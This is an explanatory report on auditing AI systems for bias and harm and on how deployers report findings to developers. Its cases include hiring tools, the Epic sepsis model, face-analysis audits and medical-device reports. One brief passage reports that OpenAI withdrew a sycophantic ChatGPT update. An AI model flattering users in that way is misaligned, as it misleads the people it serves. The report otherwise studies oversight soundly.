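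The clustering method was very likely to find the students whom DUO's profile penalised, because it grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three characteristics that the profile used to calculate its scores. Linking these students to migration background still required official statistics. The method would be more useful for software with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can read the rule directly. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts, who have to decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

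### Whether it matters who pays the auditor

DUO commissioned an audit of its own process and received a damaging report, so auditors don't always favour the client who pays them. Stronger evidence on client-paid audits comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The most polluting factories had to submit an audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical factory in the study cost around 40,000, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements.

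The study covered 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats.

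Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, but 59% were above it on the repeat visits. The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

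Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for soot and dust fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool, but the design can't support that claim. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe an auditor on a fixed fee if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors.

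Audits of algorithms may not produce the same results as Gujarat's pollution audits, for two reasons. First, Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the factories in the previous year, so an honest report had consequences. Second, a pollution reading has a correct value, while an auditor of a hiring tool must choose which groups, outcome and period to examine, and another auditor could reasonably choose differently. Repeat audits would therefore catch invented numbers much more easily than choices that make the tool look good.

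The study that pymetrics funded is an example of that second problem. Raji and colleagues point out that pymetrics helped frame the study's questions. The researchers who conducted the study correctly confirmed the company's constraint on group differences, but that did not establish whether applicants faced adverse impact when the system was used.

### Rules for auditors

Research on other kinds of audit gives some guidance on which rules would help. Raji and colleagues cite studies finding that car owners who could choose their inspector picked a lenient one, and that auditors who hoped to sell a client other services produced more favourable or lower-quality audits. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Requiring clients to change auditors regularly might reduce this leniency, but the evidence on rotation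 is mixed, because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works.

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The board could discipline auditors, decide whether to require rotation, and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. Financial auditors whom the American board could inspect did better work than those it could not, which is some evidence for the model. The Senate bill would have the deployer choose and pay the auditor. In every scheme Raji and colleagues examined where the audited company picks and pays an outside auditor, the auditor needs accreditation.

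A board would also need standards for the evidence. Zaccour and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has properly defined an adequate dataset for an audit, so the audited company usually decides what to provide. A company can then appear cooperative while handing over poor data that hides a disparity. A standard could start from the comparison the auditor has to make and require data good enough for it.

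Another standard would settle who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. If the law presumes a system harmless, the auditor must find strong evidence against it, and the supermarket with 100 applicants of each sex would nearly always pass. If the law presumes harm, the supermarket must produce strong evidence that any gap is tolerable, and it would nearly always fail. Neither presumption seems right for every system, but presuming harm is easier to defend where a wrong decision can deprive someone of medical care or a basic income, and where the deployer could have collected better data but chose not to.

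## What a summary report reveals to the developer

The warehouse operator's auditor traced an impact ratio of 0.5 to a higher cutoff, to the recruiters' choices and perhaps to a question about employment gaps that the operator had added to the form. The developer gets only the operator's summary. If it reads "Our auditor found that we interviewed women at half the rate of men, and we are taking action", the developer might retrain the model even though deleting the question about employment gaps would have helped more.

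To respond sensibly, a developer has to answer five questions:

- Is there harm? The summary needs numbers of people as well as a ratio, because interviewing 25 women and 50 men from equal groups gives 0.5, and so does interviewing one woman and two men.
- Whom does it affect? This takes separate numbers for each group, including groups that combine characteristics, such as Black women.
- Under which version and settings did it happen? The developer needs the version number, the cutoff and the date of every change.
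- What caused it? The numbers have to cover each step, from the score to the interview to the job, along with whatever the auditor tested.
- At how many deployers is it happening? No single summary can answer this, however detailed it is.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the developer is expected to work out most of this from the summaries it receives, and to assess whether each customer is complying with its contract. But customers that found no harm don't send a summary.

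### Twenty employers with the same gap

Now suppose the fault lies in the model, so all twenty employers have the supermarket's 6-point gap, and each gets 100 applicants of each sex a year. Each employer's test has a 16% chance of detecting the gap, so about three of the twenty will find it, hire an auditor and send a summary, while the other 17 will record no harm.

The three summaries will also overstate the gap. An employer reports only if chance raises its observed gap to about 12 points or more, and the average reported gap is about 16 points.

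| Source of the figures | Average observed gap | What the developer would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Three employers that send summaries | About 16 points | Three customers are misusing a sound tool |
| 17 employers that send nothing | About 4 points | Nothing, because it never sees these figures |
| All twenty together | About 6 points | The tool has a moderate problem everywhere |

The number of summaries reporting a gap is weak evidence alone. If the tool were harmless, the chance that three or more of the twenty would show a significant gap against women would be only about 1%. But that calculation assumes that all twenty employers ran the same test on a similar number of people. Three employers whose own practices caused serious problems would also produce three such summaries.

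Pooling the numbers from all employers makes the gap much easier to detect. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the standard error of the gap is √(0.3924/2,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The true gap of 6 points is more than four times that, and the test has about 99% power. Each employer would have to send only four numbers: how many men applied, how many were selected, and the same two numbers for women. The developer needs them from every employer, including those that found no harm.

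Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, use the same four counts to audit a language model without sharing anyone's records. In one experiment, they divided online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each measured whether the model treated comments about two groups differently. When the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. When their comments differed greatly, the span was 1.81, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up the counts gave exactly the same result as a single auditor would have got from all the comments.

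### When a total misleads

That result is reassuring for one model that everybody uses in the same way. Employers choose their own cutoffs and fill different jobs, so a simple total can create a gap that no employer has:

| | Men: applied / selected | Women: applied / selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 / 40 | 20 / 10 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 / 2 | 80 / 8 | 1.00 |
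| Both together | 100 / 42 | 100 / 18 | 0.43 |

Both employers treat men and women alike, but most of the women applied to the one that selects few people. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a disparity, as when the warehouse's ratio was 0.50 but the overall ratio was 0.93.

The remedy is to compare men and women within each employer first, and then average the gaps. A common method gives each employer this weight:

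weight = men × women ÷ (men + women)

The average gap is the sum of each weight times its gap, divided by the sum of the weights. For employers A and B it is zero, as it should be. For the twenty identical employers it is 6 points, and the test keeps its high power. The developer should also look at each employer's result, since an average can't show when most of the harm comes from one warehouse.

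Employers with several kinds of job should send separate numbers for each one. In the pymetrics data, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the usual threshold, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in about one in six of those positions. They recommend measuring every position separately and note that New York City's official example appears to merge all of a vendor's data across jobs and employers.

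Totals can also hide a group of people. Here an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups:

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Women selected | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Comparing by sex alone or race alone gives an impact ratio of 1.0, but White men and Black women have half the chance of the other two groups. A developer that received only the totals could not detect this. The bill asks the developer to identify "which protected characteristic" is involved, and the singular wording may encourage employers to report one characteristic at a time.

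An employer can divide its applicants only so finely. Two sexes, five racial groups, two age bands and disability status make 40 combinations, so the supermarket would have an average of five applicants in each. Pooling applicants across all twenty employers would raise the average to 100, so pooling matters most for the smallest groups.

Averaging over time can also make a gap harder to detect. If an update in July introduces the 6-point gap at all twenty employers, the gap for the whole year is 3 points, and a test on the pooled yearly numbers has about 56% power. If the employers report each version separately, the developer can test the second half of the year alone. That test includes only 1,000 applicants of each sex but has 86% power.

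### People whom every employer rejects

Even perfect counts from every employer can miss some harms. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the five decisions are unrelated, about 31 people will be rejected everywhere. If the employers all use the same score and cutoff, they will all reject the same 500. Each employer's table shows 500 rejections out of 1,000 in both cases.

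*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with an example of three companies assessing the same ten excellent candidates. If each company wrongly rejects two, its error rate is 20%, whichever two it rejects. But the harm is much worse if all three reject the same two people, because those two are left without a job.

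Toups and colleagues also examined commercial AI services for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. When one service became more accurate, on average only 10% of its improvement came from cases that its competitors had also got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. A developer that tracked only its average error rate could therefore see progress while the people whom every system failed gained little.

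In hiring, the clearest evidence again comes from the pymetrics data. However many positions people applied for, they were rejected from all of them more often than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison for an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found no such excess. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in several ways, including the level of the jobs. One likely reason for the excess in the pymetrics data is that the company kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs.

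The harm also depends on where people apply. When pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. People apply for far fewer jobs than that, and in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been unrelated.

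Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm for all decisions raises the risk of systemic exclusion. They also argue that a single algorithm built by combining many different ones can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. Their argument is a good reason not to condemn shared software in principle, but the people whom a particular tool rejects everywhere still need to be counted. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether those people would have been good at the jobs.

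Counting them requires following each applicant from one employer to the next, which can't be done from a summary of totals. A developer that hosts the tool already has the scores and could do the first part of the analysis itself if its contracts allowed it.

### How thin real reports can be

No law yet requires deployers to send developers summaries like those in the Senate bill, so nobody can study real ones. The nearest comparison is medical devices, for which manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

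Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 of these reports on devices with AI, from 2010 to 2023. Basic facts were often missing:

| Missing information | Devices with AI | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
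| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

A developer that doesn't know where or when something went wrong can hardly connect it with a software version or an unusual group of patients.

Almost two-thirds of the reports were about two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. This doesn't show that they are the most dangerous, because the database has no figures on how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may just be more careful about reporting. Similarly, the three employers that send summaries could be the three most diligent.

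Some reports also pointed to the wrong cause. The manufacturer of a heart-scan analysis product reported an injury after the product missed a patient's heart problem, but its investigation found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report indicated that the device was responsible.

Reports of single events can also miss some faults. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. One patient without the disease doesn't prove the device is faulty, since an 80% chance leaves room for error. The fault appears only when someone looks at all 100 patients together, much like a gap in selection rates.

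An earlier study of 266 safety events involving AI devices suggests that a summary should cover data acquisition and how people use the device, as well as the algorithm. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* reports that 82% of the events involved problems with acquiring the data that the AI needed, while only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Mistakes in how people used the devices were relatively more common in the events that harmed patients. These figures come from reported events, so they may not reflect all failures.

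Official summaries can also omit important information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device that the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Many of the published decision summaries lacked demographic information or any assessment of bias. Only 5.2% of the devices had reported adverse events after they went on sale, which could mean that the devices are safe or that few people report problems.

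The difficulty extends beyond the United States. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most did not label devices as using AI. Approvals, safety reports and recalls are typically kept in separate places, and a product's name may differ between countries. Even after identifying a product correctly, the researchers found it hard to tell whether evidence about an old version still applied to the current one.

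At least one published audit summary in hiring looks complete but gives the reader very little information. HackerRank, which runs online tests for job candidates, sells software that checks webcam images for signs of cheating, such as an empty chair or a second person. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) gives this software an overall "PASS" under New York City's law, with a selection rate and an impact ratio of exactly 1.000 for every group.

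The figures come from a public collection of face photographs because HackerRank did not have candidates' self-reported race and sex. HackerRank also ran the tests itself. The rates measure how often the software left a single photograph unflagged, but in use it flags a candidate for having no face in view only after 90% of that person's images show none. The report lists the settings tested as "N/A" and gives no results by employer. BABL AI warns that the data were limited in amount and quality, and that the audit did not certify the model as free of bias.

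This information comes from the developer, HackerRank, whereas a summary under the Senate bill would go to the developer. Still, a developer that received a summary in this format would learn almost nothing about real candidates, such as someone who keeps moving out of view because of a disability.

In the standards agency's report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues list the "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the main gaps. They quote research on general-purpose AI models which found that developers don't know how customers use a model unless those customers monitor its use and tell them. One workshop participant asked, "Under what circumstances are things reported up vs down", which suggests that even specialists have no settled rule. The report collects opinions and earlier research, so it can't show how often harm has continued because no one reported it.

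### Why employers hold information back

Some reasons for sending a thin summary are good. Suppose the clinic had 40 applicants, three of them disabled, and selected none of the three. Anyone who knew that a disabled friend had applied could learn from the table that the clinic had rejected their friend. Removing names isn't always enough to protect people's identities. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and other details in an incident report could help outsiders identify a person. They also note that promises to business customers can block the sharing of activity logs.

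Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, at least between companies that already work together. An employer might want to conceal its cutoff or the extra questions it asks, but the developer needs those facts to find the cause. The Senate bill is unclear about whether the employer can withhold them. It makes the summary "subject to" its protections for trade secrets and privacy, but those protections concern only what companies must disclose to the public. An employer could argue that the protections let it black out its settings, and the developer could reply that a private summary isn't a public disclosure.

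Legal exposure probably matters more to most employers, as it may have to those that declined to post their New York audits. Bommasani and colleagues point out that evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start a discrimination investigation, and a small employer can get a low ratio by chance. The developer must also check whether customers follow their contracts, so an employer that set a cutoff against the developer's advice would be supplying evidence against itself.

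Section 202 of the bill bans combining different customers' data. This would almost certainly prevent the developer from tracking applicants across employers to find those whom every employer rejected. It is uncertain whether the ban would also prevent the developer from adding up twenty tables of counts.

The wording favours a broad reading. The clause covers "data", although the bill separately defines "personal data" and excludes information that can't be linked to anyone. The drafters could have used that narrower term if they had meant to protect only personal records. However, the bill also requires the developer to determine whether its software is causing a disparate impact, which is very hard to do one summary at a time, and requires the FTC to consider companies' need to share information when it writes the rules. A sentence allowing developers to combine counts for the annual review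 would resolve the ambiguity with little risk to anyone's privacy.

### Ways to share the numbers

The simplest approach is a table of counts with a rule for hiding small numbers. The clinic could leave out any group with fewer than ten applicants. It would have to hide other figures too. If it published the total (40 applied, 17 selected) and the figures for everyone without a disability (37 applied, 17 selected), a reader could subtract one from the other and learn that three people with a disability applied and none were selected.

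This protects individuals, but it removes the groups whose data most needs pooling. If each of the twenty employers had eight deaf applicants, all of them would leave that row out, and the developer would receive no data on any of the 160 applicants.

Secure pooling avoids this by adding the numbers before anyone sees them. Suppose three employers selected 5, 2 and 4 deaf applicants. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

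- The first and second employers agree on 37, the second and third on 12, and the third and first on 50.
- The first sends 5 + 37 − 50 = −8.
- The second sends 2 − 37 + 12 = −23.
- The third sends 4 − 12 + 50 = 42.

The secret numbers cancel out when the developer adds −8, −23 and 42, leaving the correct total of 11. The developer can't work out any employer's count from these messages alone. Employers could also use this method to total their weights and, separately, their weights multiplied by their gaps, so the developer could calculate the fairer average.

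Secure pooling works well for detecting a moderate fault that affects every customer. It is much worse for finding the warehouse, because it hides which employer has the large gap. It also makes errors and false figures harder to catch. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who invent their counts can make an unfair model look fair. Their defence gives less weight to any participant whose figures don't fit that participant's earlier ones, but it works only if somebody can see each participant's figures.

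Voluntary participation weakens any method of pooling. *FedCF* (2025) proposes an audit in which organizations choose whether to take part, and those that do send only summary values. Its guarantee covers only people like those in the participants' data. If the employers with the worst records stayed out, the developer could get a precise result that doesn't cover them.

A neutral body could solve several of these problems by collecting every employer's counts, checking them, giving the developer the pooled results, and identifying an employer only if its gap was large. The FTC could do this under the Senate bill, because the clause on combining data binds only the developer and its customers. The FTC would already receive the findings of no harm, but it would have to require employers to include their counts. It is unclear whether it would have the staff for this.

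Follow-up requests to employers, which the FTC's rules would govern, can help explain one unusual result, but judging by the medical reports, they are a poor substitute for a complete form. Babic and colleagues quote a manufacturer that tried several times to contact a user and got no reply. A business customer may be easier to reach than a patient, but by the time the developer asks, the recruiter may have left or the employer may have deleted the applications. The FTC would use its power better by letting developers request the basic counts from all their customers every year, whether or not they found harm.

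For most employers, a table of counts with the small cells hidden seems the best starting point, because it is cheap to produce and shows the developer where a problem is. Secure pooling could then cover the small groups that the table leaves out. Employers' fear of lawsuits is harder to address. A rule that stopped developers from using the counts to enforce their contracts would be reasonable, but one that kept the counts from regulators or courts would protect employers at the expense of the people they had harmed.

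### The minimum contents of a summary

A useful summary could be only two or three pages long. These are the fields it would need:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Number of people who applied and whom the employer selected, for each job and group, including combined groups and people whose group is unknown | Is there harm, and whom does it affect? |
| How the employer defined the outcome, and the smallest gap its test would probably have found | Is there harm, or could the check not tell? |
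| Harms that the counts can't show, such as an online test that freezes, with the number of people who reported them | Is there harm, and whom does it affect? |
| Software version, cutoff and other settings, with separate counts before and after each change | Under which version and settings? |
| Questions or data that the employer added, and how recruiters used the scores | What caused it? |
| Results at each step, what the auditor tested, and what access the auditor had | What caused it? |
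| A return from every employer that uses the tool, including those that found no harm or could not tell | At how many deployers? |

The definition of the outcome belongs on the list because a badly chosen outcome can make a harmful system pass, as measuring costs did for the hospital software. The auditor's access also matters, since a finding of no fault in the model is weak evidence if the auditor never examined it.

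An employer that found no harm could leave the rows on the cause blank. It could send its counts, its definitions, any complaints, and the version and settings it used. It should already have collected most of this for the yearly check.

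## How developers act on findings

If the warehouse operator sends the developer a summary with every field filled in, someone at the developer still has to check whether it is right and decide what, if anything, to change.

### From a summary to a repair

If the developer hosts the tool, it can start by checking the operator's summary against its own logs. The logs might show that 260 people started an application, while the operator counted 200. The missing 60 could be people who gave up when the online test froze, so it is worth calling the operator about the mismatch before changing the model.

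The developer then tries to reproduce the result by running the 200 applications through the same version with the same settings. It should again find 60 men and 40 women above the cutoff. If it doesn't, the operator may have recorded the wrong version or changed a setting during the year. The developer can't rerun the recruiters' choices, so it has to rely on the auditor for that part of the finding.

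The developer changes one thing at a time to locate the fault. Rescoring applicants without the question about employment gaps removes most of the difference between women and men at the new cutoff, which points to the employer that added the question. But the developer should also check other employers that raised their cutoffs. If women fall behind there too, without the question, the model is probably also at fault. And if the tool lets any employer add a question about employment gaps, another one will, so the developer may need to fix the tool even when the problem began with one employer.

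The developer could retrain the model, lock a setting or add a page to the instructions. Adding a page is cheapest but probably least effective, since the person who sets the cutoff may never read it. A warning that appears whenever an employer chooses a cutoff outside the tested range would be harder to miss.

Other customers need to hear about a serious fault before the repair is ready. The U.S. Senate bill requires the contract to include a method for telling deployers about "material changes" to the software, but the required terms don't expressly include a warning about a fault the developer hasn't fixed yet. A customer with some reason to look could ask for the developer's annual review or read the published summary.

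The developer also has to test whether the repair worked, but can learn little from the yearly reports. Employers send nothing when they find no harm, which is what happens after a successful repair, but an employer that still has the supermarket's 6-point gap would also find nothing 84% of the time. With counts from all twenty employers, the developer could compare the year before the repair with the year after. This test would have about an 85% chance of detecting that a 6-point gap had disappeared, but only a 32% chance of detecting that it had halved. With counts from a single employer, the chance of detecting even a complete repair is about 10%.

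A quicker test is to score last year's applications with both versions. Because the applicants are the same, chance variation in who applied can't explain a difference in their scores. This test won't show what recruiters do with the new scores, so the developer still needs the later counts.

### How long a yearly chain takes

A harm that begins just after one yearly assessment may wait 12 months for the next. Suppose the audit then takes three months, which is an assumption because the bill sets no limit. The summary takes up to one more month, and it may reach the developer just after a yearly review, which adds up to 12:

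12 + 3 + 1 + 12 = 28 months

This 28-month delay is close to the worst case under these assumptions. If the harm starts at a random point in the year and the summary arrives at a random point in the developer's year, the two waits of up to 12 months average six months each, and the total delay averages 16 months. At the warehouse, 25 women a year miss out on an interview, so about 58 miss out in the 28 months before the developer starts on a repair.

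Most of the waiting is avoidable:

| Arrangement | Next check | Audit | Summary | Developer's review | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chain | 12 months | 3 | 1 | 12 | 28 months |
| Developer reads each summary when it arrives | 12 months | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 months |
| Deployer tells the developer as soon as a check finds harm | 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 months |
| The same, with monthly checks | 1 month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 month |

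The bill allows developers to read summaries as they arrive, which takes almost no effort. It also requires developers and deployers to take "reasonable measures" against any harm that an impact assessment identifies. It sets no deadline for these measures, but a developer that left a summary unread for eleven months would have trouble arguing that it had acted reasonably.

Immediate notice saves more time but brings more false alarms, because the developer hears of a gap before an auditor has examined it. If the tool is harmless and all twenty employers run one test a year at the 5% level, the developer gets about one false notice a year, which is tolerable. Monthly tests would produce about twelve. The one-month figure is also optimistic for a small employer, since eight men and eight women a month are enough to reveal only a very large gap.

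A sensible rule would require immediate notice of faults that shut people out completely, such as the frozen online test, and of gaps too large to be due to chance. The warehouse's gap would qualify because its entire confidence interval is below 0.8. Less certain findings could wait for the audit. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update in about a week, but it ran the service itself, heard from users directly and had the previous version ready to restore. A developer whose software runs under terms set by twenty employers would rarely act that quickly.

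### Face-analysis companies after a public audit

Some of the best evidence that companies respond to findings comes from audits of software that classifies faces as male or female. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of members of parliament, chosen to balance sex and skin type. The auditors sent the companies the results that December and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

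Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference in error rates between the groups that each product served best and worst.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
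| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, IBM, Microsoft and Face++. Their overall error rates also fell. IBM released its new version in 66 days, while Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The auditors also didn't choose companies at random. The timing of the updates is stronger evidence, especially since IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs. But this is evidence about public naming, and a private summary that only the developer reads would create much less pressure.

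When IBM checked its own repair on a copy of the test, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Developers can make a similar choice without meaning to mislead anyone, so they should test a repair with the same measure as the original finding.

Developers may also repair only the task that auditors tested. *Saving Face* (2020) describes a later audit in which Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing gender, the task on which they had been publicly audited, but large disparities on other tasks. Repairs can also create new problems. When IBM tried to build a more diverse set of faces, it used Flickr photographs without their subjects' consent. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition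 market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Withdrawing a product is sometimes the right response to a finding, but these companies were responding to much more than error rates.

Developers' promises are harder to track than their software releases. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits, reports that Facebook committed to a new advertising system after a civil rights audit, but found no information on whether the company built it.

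### The sepsis model that hospitals measured differently

Epic, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Such models are commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. The model's advertised AUC was 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022).

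In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on data from 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and often raised false alarms.

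Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored two other studies, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. The two sides partly agreed on the second objection. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when sepsis begins. The two sides had therefore measured different things, and would have had to agree on an outcome before either could reproduce the other's result.

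Later work supported both explanations, a weak model and a difficult setting. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a fault in the model itself. The model looked accurate partly because its inputs included tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis, when a warning gives them very little new information.

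#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, 17 months after the Michigan study. Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it uses a newer clinical definition called Sepsis-3, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. These changes match two of the points in dispute, but that doesn't prove the study caused them. An Epic spokesperson said Sepsis-3 didn't exist when the company developed its first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). Researchers had published the definition in 2016, two years before the first model's release, so Epic could have revised the model sooner.

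Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The old version ran silently on the same patients, which makes the comparison unusually fair. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 versus the old version's 0.65 to 0.84. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

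The right settings still varied widely between hospitals:

| Health system | AUC, new version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would miss many more patients than it does at 14. A developer therefore can't fix this kind of model once for every hospital, and each one has to test its own copy. Michigan's results also leave out the 30% of its sepsis cases that began in the first hour, before a blood count the model needs was available. A cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases.

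The new version's alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model seem more accurate than it was, though recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. False alarms remain a burden, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

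Many hospitals haven't benefited from the repair. In August 2025, almost three years after the new version's release, 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one. Customers have to install the new version, and local training probably slows this down.

### Doctors' comments on an AI scribe

A more recent case began with users' comments instead of an audit. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The scribe was made by Abridge, and the feedback came from a large US hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025.

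The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 physicians but included only 467 written comments, from 55 physicians. The researchers grouped the comments by topic and removed 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the 390 that remained, 72 (18.5%) concerned medication, such as wrong doses, misspelt drug names or vague instructions for tapering off a drug. Others described diagnoses the scribe had invented or statements it had attributed to the wrong person.

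A developer couldn't use these figures as error rates. One physician wrote 151 of the comments, and many complaints about sleep medicine seem to come mainly from one specialist. The 415 physicians who wrote nothing may have had no problems, or may have just corrected the notes. In a separate survey covering several scribes, some physicians praised the notes as accurate while others described invented findings.

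The comments are still specific enough to act on. Abridge could stage appointments in which a doctor explains a tapering dose, check whether the scribe records it correctly, and repeat the same appointments after a repair. It could also compare the scribe's drafts with the notes doctors signed to find corrections that nobody reported. Dai and colleagues propose reporting systems in which the hospital system passes such findings to the vendor. The scribe study was about detecting errors and reports no vendor response, so it is evidence that useful feedback exists, but it doesn't show whether anyone used it.

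### Why a developer might act, or avoid knowing

A developer that investigates a finding creates a record of what it knew. If the developer concludes in its annual review that the model is at fault, a rejected applicant's lawyer can quote the review. The developer is safer if it concludes that a customer chose a bad setting. Epic's argument about local calibration had some merit, but every developer has a reason to make the same argument, and customers have their own reasons to stay quiet.

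A contract may leave it unclear who must repair a fault. Under the Senate bill, both companies must mitigate harm, and no contract can release either from liability. The bill requires the contract to set out each party's "rights and obligations", but not who makes repairs, by when or at whose expense. The warehouse operator could wait for a new model while the developer waits for the operator to lower its cutoff. A short clause would prevent this, for example by giving the developer 30 days to reply to a summary and say which company will do what, and requiring the operator to restore the old cutoff in the meantime.

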